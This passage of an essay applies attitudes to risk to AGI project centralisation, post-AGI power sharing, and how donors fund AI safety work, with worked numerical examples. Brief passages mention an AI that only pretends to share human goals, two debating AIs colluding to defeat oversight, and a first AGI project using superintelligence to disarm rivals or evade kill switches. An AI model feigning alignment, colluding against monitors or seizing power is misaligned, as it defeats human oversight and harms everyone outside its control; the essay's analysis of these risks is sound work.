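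Racing could also make each project less careful. If racing lowered each project's chance of turning out well from 0.70 to 0.65, three projects with equal influence would have a mean of 0.65 and a variance of about 0.08. A risk-neutral person would choose the single project for its higher mean. Bob and the square-root chooser would choose the three projects, though Bob would prefer them only slightly.

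Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* applies all three rules to the people who hold power after superintelligence arrives. In its model, most of them don't care what happens in distant galaxies. A few, called bodhisattvas, would fill those galaxies with flourishing beings, and a few rivals want the same space for something else. If bodhisattvas and rivals each make up one in 10,000 powerholders, a world with 100 powerholders achieves about 1% of the possible value on average, because it probably contains no bodhisattva. With 10,000 powerholders the average is 43%, and with 100,000 it is about 50%. Adding more powerholders after that narrows the spread but leaves the mean at about 50%.

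The model also includes "destroyers", any one of whom could reduce the value of everything to zero. If one powerholder in 100,000 is a destroyer, the average is 39% with 10,000 powerholders but only 18% with 100,000. The essay puts the best number of powerholders between 10,000 and a million, based on a range of guesses about such rates. It assumes that powerholders differ as much as people chosen at random. Members of a small group that seized power together would be much more alike, so they would add far less diversity than the same number of strangers.

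### Half the resources or an even chance of all of them

Groups that want to control the future can share it or compete for all of it. Someone whose values are linear in resources thinks twice the resources are exactly twice as good, so they are indifferent between getting half of everything and having an even chance of getting all or nothing. Someone with diminishing value prefers the half, and so does Bob, for the same reasons that each would take a sure $50 over a coin flip for $100.

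Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this reasoning to the United States and China. In its example, each country has an even chance of dominating the world with 10,000 units of resources and otherwise keeps 1 unit. They could instead agree to have 5,000 each. If each country values resources by their logarithm, the gamble is worth the same as a guaranteed 100 units, and either country would accept an even split unless its chance of winning was above about 92%. The result depends heavily on how the countries value resources. If they value resources by their square root, the gamble is worth about 2,550 units, and a country would refuse an even split once its chance of winning passed 70%. A risk-neutral country would refuse as soon as its chance reached 50%.

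Such an agreement is easiest to make while neither side knows who will win. Once one side is confident of winning, it has little reason to sign the agreement or keep to it. The essay suggests that the two countries could grow at the same pace, each watching the other and able to retaliate against small breaches before either could dominate. It compares this with the treaty that limited defences against nuclear missiles, which left both superpowers vulnerable so that neither would gain by attacking.

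Compromise can also help people who are neutral about risk, because groups often want different things. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines people who want to preserve wild ecosystems competing with people who want to end the suffering of wild animals. Each side has an even chance of taking control, which is worth 100 to the winner and 0 to the loser, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. They could instead agree to keep the large animals and the variety of species that the first group values most, while removing much of the suffering. If each side considers this 60% as good as total victory, each gets 60 for certain, which raises the mean and removes the spread.

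A person with increasing returns to resources would still refuse an equal division. Tomasik thinks such people are rare, but gives the example of someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. To that person, half the available matter is worth a quarter as much as all of it, while a 50% chance of getting all of it is worth half as much.

Whether people with linear values can gain from trade depends on how many of them take part. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives an example in which everyone values simulated copies of themselves a thousand times as much as happy lives in general, and cares almost nothing for copies of other people. If a million of them agree to spend everything on happy lives, each gets a million times as many of those lives as they could fund alone, and is therefore a thousand times better off by their own standards.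 Two superpowers would gain from a similar agreement only if each valued the shared good more than half as much as its own. A few AGI projects that each served one leader could therefore miss most of these gains, even if the leaders were willing to bargain.

Bargaining can also make things worse. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that some groups might threaten to create things that others consider terrible, to extract resources from them. If they carried out those threats, some of the future could be worse than nothing. A single project would avoid this danger by leaving nobody else with enough power to make such a threat.

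### Preferring compromises or coin flips

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, drew a related distinction in a 2020 essay on concave and convex dispositions. People with a concave disposition would rather compromise between two opposed policies than flip a coin to choose one, while people with a convex disposition would rather flip the coin because they expect half-measures to fail. The two groups differ mainly in how they think the world responds to their actions, so a risk-neutral person could have either disposition.

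Hadshar and Davidson suggest a compromise in which a central AGI project would do only the first stage of training and the safety tests. It would have to give several companies access to models nearly as good as its best, which they could adapt and sell. If a fully central project and fully separate ones are each worth 0.6, the compromise might be worth 0.8 if it combined central safety checks with competition. It might be worth only 0.4 if the companies still raced while the central project held most of the power. In the second case, even a coin flip between the two extremes would be better.

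### One person in charge or many

Separate projects may also behave differently depending on who runs them. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta and Elon Musk controls xAI, whereas boards, executives and investors share power at some other developers. One argument against control by individuals is that it makes companies' policies more variable, because some leaders will be very cautious and others very reckless, while committees tend to settle on something in between.

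A reckless developer can speed up the whole field more than a cautious one can slow it down. Suppose the fastest of three companies sets the pace. If committees run all three, each chooses a speed of 5, whereas if individuals run them, each is equally likely to choose 3 or 7. The average choice is 5 in both cases, but with individuals in charge there is an 87.5% chance that at least one chooses 7, which raises the average pace from 5 to 6.5.

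The reply is that variability helps if the default is bad, as it does for projects that start below a threshold. If humanity can survive a pace of 3 but not a pace of 5, the committees are certain to cause a disaster, while the individuals have a 12.5% chance of avoiding it. But if a pace of 5 is safe and 7 is not, the committees are certain to avoid disaster, and the individuals still have only a 12.5% chance. Individual control may also make it easier for someone who wants to survive to stop a company, whereas a worried executive in a large bureaucracy may be unable to change its course.

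Some critics also think that Meta, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek have been less careful than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, perhaps because people who gain sole control of a company tend to be unusually willing to take risks. Six companies are too few to show that this is true. But if it is, individual control makes the average policy worse as well as more variable, which weakens the case for individual control.

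A merger makes it more important who is in control. With several companies, a bad leader at one may face resistance from the others. If one person runs the only project, the outcome depends on that person's judgement. MacAskill's proposal would also create a single project, but no government could make the project's major decisions alone.

### If the first project governs the world

The world government in Bostrom's bioweapons example was a deliberate choice, but Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Hadshar, describes how one could arise without anyone intending it. The first project to build AGI has to decide whose instructions the AI will follow, and the obvious answer is its own governing board. If AGI then improves itself quickly into superintelligence, the board might control an automated economy and a new army before anyone else could catch up. It could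 then disarm other countries or stop them from building their own superintelligence. Nobody could force the board to give power back, though it might choose to.

This is less likely if AI improves slowly or depends on outside suppliers. It is also less likely if a private company builds AGI first, because the company's government could notice and seize control. An international project is harder to restrain, since its members might include most of the countries strong enough to resist it and all the main suppliers of advanced chips.

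MacAskill and Hadshar nonetheless think the possibility strengthens the case for an international project. If the first AGI project will rule the world, they would prefer a coalition of democracies to a single government, because the other members could oppose one that turned authoritarian. They think it matters less whether every country has a vote, since moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number of people with a say by a hundred million, and extending representation from hundreds of millions to everyone multiplies it by only about ten. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join such a project.

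They would fix each country's share of the votes, because AGI could make very rapid population growth possible, and a country might otherwise create enough new citizens to take over. Countries outside the project would receive large benefits and assurances about their sovereignty, so that they have less reason to steal the model or attack the data centres. MacAskill's draft treaty also makes the arrangement temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner.

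A deadline would reduce the risk of lock-in only if the members could still enforce it when it arrived. By then the project might be far stronger than any outside government, so the split weights and kill switches would have to work against people who could use superintelligence to get around them.

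## A funder choosing among uncertain safety projects

A private donor cannot decide whether governments merge AI projects or halt them. She can fund a small part of the work, such as a research group or a policy campaign, but most grants of this kind will probably change nothing. A donor who dislikes risk might avoid them if she mainly worries that her money will achieve nothing, or favour them if she mainly worries about disaster, which these grants make a little less likely.

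### Insurance and long shots

Suppose a catastrophe has a value of 0, any other future has a value of 1, and a programme lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10.0% to 9.9%. The mean value of the future rises from 0.900 to 0.901, and the variance falls from 0.0900 to 0.0892. Like insurance, the programme helps only in cases that would otherwise have gone badly.

If the programme never backfires, the funder has a 0.1% chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 99.9% chance of changing nothing. Her average effect is 0.001, the same gain as before, but the standard deviation of her effect is about 0.032, or 32 times the average. She could reduce that spread to zero by keeping her money.

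Bob squares the probability of the better outcome, so the programme's value depends on which probability he uses. If he squares the world's chance of survival, the programme is worth 0.901² − 0.900², or about 0.0018, which is more than its risk-neutral value of 0.001. If he squares the chance that his own grant matters, it is worth 0.001², or one millionth. On the first measure he would choose the programme over a health charity that would add 0.0005 for certain, and on the second he would choose the charity.

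### When cautious givers do worse together

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that being risk-averse about the difference one makes conflicts with wanting the world to go well. In their main example, Rio and Renzo each choose between two projects. The safe one saves two lives but does a little harm. The risky one saves either four lives or none, with equal probability. If both choose the risky project, exactly one will succeed, so together they are certain to save four lives.

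Each looks only at his own effect and prefers the safe project. If they weigh their effects as Bob does, the risky project is worth one life to each of them, so they would choose the safe project even if it did harm as bad as losing half a life. Together they would then achieve the equivalent of three lives saved instead of four, which both consider worse.

The example depends on how the two risky projects are linked, but many independent gambles have a similar effect. Suppose each of 1,000 donors can either save one life for certain or take an independent 1% chance of saving 200. If all of them choose the certain option, as Bob would, they save 1,000 lives. If all of them gamble, they save 2,000 on average and have about a 93% chance of saving more than 1,000.

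A single giver can also go wrong. In another example, the world will be worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. She can add 10 either way, or add nothing on heads and slightly more than 20 on tails. The first option leaves the world worth 20 on heads and 10 on tails. The second leaves it worth 10 on heads and slightly more than 20 on tails, so it is better for anyone who cares how the world goes. A giver who applies the square root to her own effect chooses the first. She would choose the second only if it added more than 40 on tails.

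Greaves and colleagues don't conclude that such preferences are wrong. People can reasonably want their own lives to have meaning, but that differs from benevolence. Rio and Renzo could also avoid the bad result by disliking risk in what they achieve together. But it is hard to see why the group should stop at two people, and as it grows, this attitude becomes much like caring about the world as a whole.

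Buchak's *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* is more favourable to caution, arguing that avoiding risk, or disliking unknown probabilities, can each be a good reason to divide money among several charities. If two charities each have an independent 50% chance of doing no good, splitting a gift cuts the chance of achieving nothing from 50% to 25%. That matters to a donor who wants some assurance of having helped, but if one charity is better on average, splitting the gift reduces the expected benefit to other people.

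### How attitudes to risk reorder causes

In 2023 Rethink Priorities estimated how much good $1,000 would do under several attitudes to risk. It modeled two kinds of existential risk projects. "Risky" projects had a larger expected effect but a lower chance of having any effect and a higher chance of backfiring. "Conservative" projects had the opposite features. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of value, 4 means at least 10,000, and a negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. The units vary between columns, so scores are best compared within a column.

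| Project | Risk-neutral | Averse to risk in own effect | Averse to the worst outcomes | Averse to the worst outcomes and to unknown probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, effects last 10,000 to 100,000 years | 5 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| Conservative, effects last 10,000 to 100,000 years | 4 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Risky, effects last 100 to 1,000 years | 3 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Conservative, effects last 100 to 1,000 years | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
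| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The project at the top of the first column is at the bottom of the second. It still ranks first when the model includes aversion to the worst outcomes, represented by Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. Even slight aversion to risk in one's own effect rules out the two risky projects, and moderate aversion also rules out the two conservative ones. A risk-neutral person would accept a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people instead of saving 10 for certain. Someone who requires at least a 3% chance to make that trade should fund none of the four projects.

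Rethink Priorities' newer model, from 2026, produces an equally sharp reversal. *How the Donor Compass model works* describes a donor with $10 million who counts only human welfare and gives some weight to the far future. If she is risk-neutral, the model allocates all the money to a biosecurity fund. If she gives less weight to the most optimistic results and changes nothing else, it allocates all the money to GiveWell, which funds global health programmes. The AI fund's score falls from 1.10 × 10³⁰ to −2.71 × 10³¹, while GiveWell's barely changes, from 20,024 to 19,796.

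The sign changes because nearly all the expected benefit comes from a few extreme outcomes. The second setting reduces the weight of outcomes above the 97.5th percentile and ignores those above the 99.9th. For example, a fund with a 2% chance of gaining 100, a 3% chance of losing 10 and otherwise no effect has a mean of +1.7, but without the best 2% of outcomes its mean is about −0.3.

This setting trims only the top of the range, so it reflects distrust of optimistic estimates more than dislike of risk. Someone who distrusted pessimistic estimates just as much could get a different answer. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* now lists this kind of scepticism separately from risk aversion and describes the exact threshold as a judgement call.

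A donor who is 80% confident in the sceptical setting and 20% confident in risk-neutrality must also decide how to combine them. If the donor gives each view its share of the budget, $8 million goes to GiveWell and $2 million to biosecurity. If the donor averages the scores instead, everything goes to biosecurity, because a fifth of 10³¹ is still far more than 20,000.

### When a small funder can ignore risk

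Even a funder who cares only about the world may have a reason to be cautious, because money for safety work has diminishing returns. Funders tend to support the best projects first, so a field's second $500 million achieves less than its first. But a donor with $1 million can't noticeably change how much the next dollar achieves. If she gives twice as much, she does about twice as much good, which seems to make her risk-neutral.

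Christiano (2013), in *Risk aversion and investment for altruists*, found a flaw in this argument. Investors tend to gain and lose money together, so a small donor's losses come when other donors also have less to give. Suppose the good a field does grows with the logarithm of its budget, and that market returns are equally likely to leave that budget at $250 million or $750 million. An extra dollar does three times as much good at the lower budget as at the higher one. A donor who keeps $1 million safe will therefore do a third more good on average than one whose $1 million becomes $0.5 million or $1.5 million in step with the field's budget. Christiano still favoured shares, because their high average returns seemed to more than make up for the risk.

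Philip Trammell similarly argues in *Against much financial risk tolerance* that being small justifies taking risks only if other funders' risks are different. A critic replied that the price of preventing malaria deaths has little to do with the stock market. AI safety is a harder case because many of its donors hold shares in AI companies. Lewars (2026) warns in *Most donors get risk wrong* that a crash in those shares would remove most of the funding just when a dollar was worth most. But AI shares may do best when AI is advancing quickly, which could be when safety work is most urgent.

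Lewars also advises donors to take more risk in their grants, but to spread it. If 4% of ambitious grants are big successes, a donor who makes five has an 82% chance of having none, while a fund that makes 100 has a 98% chance of at least one. But the donor's money pays for the same expected number of successes, 0.2, whether she makes five grants herself or pays for five of the fund's. Pooling makes her more likely to have contributed to a success, but it does more good only if the fund chooses better projects or supports ones too expensive for any single donor. Lewars, who manages such a fund, argues that it can do both.

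Small new charities are an exception. Tomasik notes that one with only a few possible funders needs them to be reliable, because it could collapse without steady income and couldn't make good use of a sudden fortune.

### Projects that fail together

The 1,000 donors could rely on the law of large numbers because their gambles were independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much independence matters for safety methods. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same circumstances, the chance that all ten fail is 10%.

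Even a small overlap in the causes of failure can remove most of the benefit of adding more methods. Suppose each method fails 10% of the time, but one of those ten percentage points comes from a cause that defeats every method. With two methods, the chance of total failure is 1.8%. With three it is 1.1%, and no number of similar methods can bring it below 1%. Adding a fourth method that fails 30% of the time for unrelated reasons would reduce it to about 0.3%. A funder should therefore sometimes choose a less reliable method over a more reliable one if its weaknesses differ from those of the existing methods.

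Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven conditions that could make them fail. The cheapest methods, including training on human or AI feedback, shared nearly all their weaknesses. Others complemented each other. For example, debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, might expose an AI that only pretends to share human goals, but it could fail if the two AIs colluded. Adjusting a model's internal representations has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Six of the seven methods could fail if a model applied its training in dangerous ways in new situations. Dung and Mai call these judgements of theirs exploratory, and nobody has measured how correlated the methods' failures are.

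Safety projects can also fail together because they depend on the same institution. *Have we already lost?* (2026) argues that the AI safety community hardly exists independently of Anthropic. If so, a funder who supports ten separate groups may be supporting ten groups that all rely on one company's ideas. If the groups' donors hold Anthropic shares, the company's failure could also take away the groups' income.

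### Grants that can do harm

A small grant can do more damage than its size suggests. Suppose a policy campaign has a 10% chance of adding one unit of value and a 2% chance of causing a scandal that destroys a tenth of the value of related work. If that work is worth 100 units, the expected gain is 0.1 and the expected loss is 0.2. The damage depends on the size of the field, so it is no smaller when the donor provides only a small share of the field's funding. Rethink Priorities considers this risk especially relevant to AI grants because many groups try to influence the same governments, but its model leaves the risk out. The unilateralist's curse makes the problem worse, because a group that four careful funders have turned down can still go ahead if a fifth is too optimistic.

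Technical grants can backfire by helping developers build more powerful AI. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) points out that funders pay for alignment research without measuring how much it also advances AI capabilities.

A research programme with a 1.1% chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 1% chance of causing one lowers the total risk from 10.0% to 9.9%, just like the programme that never backfires. Someone who cares only about how the world turns out is indifferent between the two. Bob, who judges his own effect, values the programme that might backfire at about −0.02 and would rather do nothing. *Better difference-making views* suggests that this attitude tends to favour inaction in general, because almost anything a donor does might backfire.

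Rejecting every such grant would be a mistake, but a risk-neutral donor also has reason to be wary of the second programme. If its chance of causing a catastrophe is 1.2% rather than 1.0%, it does more harm than good, and few people could tell those two probabilities apart.

### Whether governance work has been too cautious

People who work on AI governance disagree about how much damage they should be willing to risk. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, argues that most policymakers have never heard of extinction risk from superintelligence. He thinks policy groups worry too much about respectability and should simply tell people about the danger. *The bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) similarly proposes judging governance work by how many minds it changes. It cites a February 2026 survey in which AI safety leaders named advocacy, policy and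 governance as top priorities. Alfour devised such a campaign, and the essay's author runs a think tank that does similar work, so both would benefit if funders agreed.

The case for caution is that a clumsy campaign could discredit more specific proposals, such as safety standards that officials were ready to adopt. A government that dismisses one warning as alarmist may also be slower to listen to the next.

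Much of this dispute concerns timing rather than attitudes to risk. Suppose a public campaign has a 20% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 15, for an expected value of 0.5. Careful policy research is certain to gain 1 if it has time to influence a law before the decisive period in AI development, and gains nothing otherwise. A risk-neutral funder should choose the campaign if she thinks the chance of having enough time is below 50%, and the research if she thinks it is higher. The campaign's wider spread is an advantage in itself only if ordinary work is very likely to fall short of what survival requires.

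### Diversifying when only one future will happen

*Playing in the dark* (2026) argues that nobody can tell which approach is working. A strong professional poker player's edge over a competent one is only about 5% of the money bet, and luck can hide it for 100,000 hands. Powerful AI will arrive only once, and the evidence about whose strategy is good is weaker than in poker. The essay therefore recommends a varied set of bets, including some that look unpromising, and compares this to a venture capital fund, where a few enormous successes pay for many failures.

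The comparison with an investor has limits. An investor adds up the returns from all her companies, so splitting her money makes the total more predictable. But if the future will be either a catastrophe or a success, the two can't be averaged, so diversification can help only by changing the chance of success.

Spreading money across projects can change the expected outcome a great deal when one success is enough. Suppose the field can fund ten approaches to alignment, each with an independent 10% chance of working, or put all its money into one and raise that approach's chance to 25%. Funding all ten gives a 65% chance that at least one works. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, this also raises the variance from 0.19 to 0.23, so the reason to fund all ten is the higher mean. If all ten rest on the same assumption and succeed or fail together, the chance is only 10%, and concentrating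 the money is better.

A diverse field doesn't require each donor to diversify. Suppose there is a 60% chance that only approach A can work and a 40% chance that only B can, and that the chance of success with the right approach is the square root of its share of the field's money. The best split is about 69% for A and 31% for B, which gives a 72% chance of success, compared with 60% if all the money goes to A. If the field spends 90% on A, a small donor's next dollar raises the chance of success twice as much if it goes to B rather than A, so she should give everything to B. Christiano similarly concluded that altruists with a common cause should invest their own money in whatever way corrects the balance of the group's investments.

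This is a better reason to fund neglected work than the one in *Playing in the dark*, which holds that ideas most people find unpromising are "systematically underpriced". If nobody can tell good ideas from bad ones, it is hard to know that the unpopular ones are better than they look, and some are unpopular because they are bad.

Funding several approaches can also teach donors which ones deserve more money. *Playing in the dark* says donors should expect to learn little this way, because early results are such weak evidence. It praises venture funds for committing their money for ten years, but a commitment that long makes sense only if the important decisions about AI are at least ten years away. If they are closer, an untested project is worth funding for what it might teach only if the lesson comes in time to be used.
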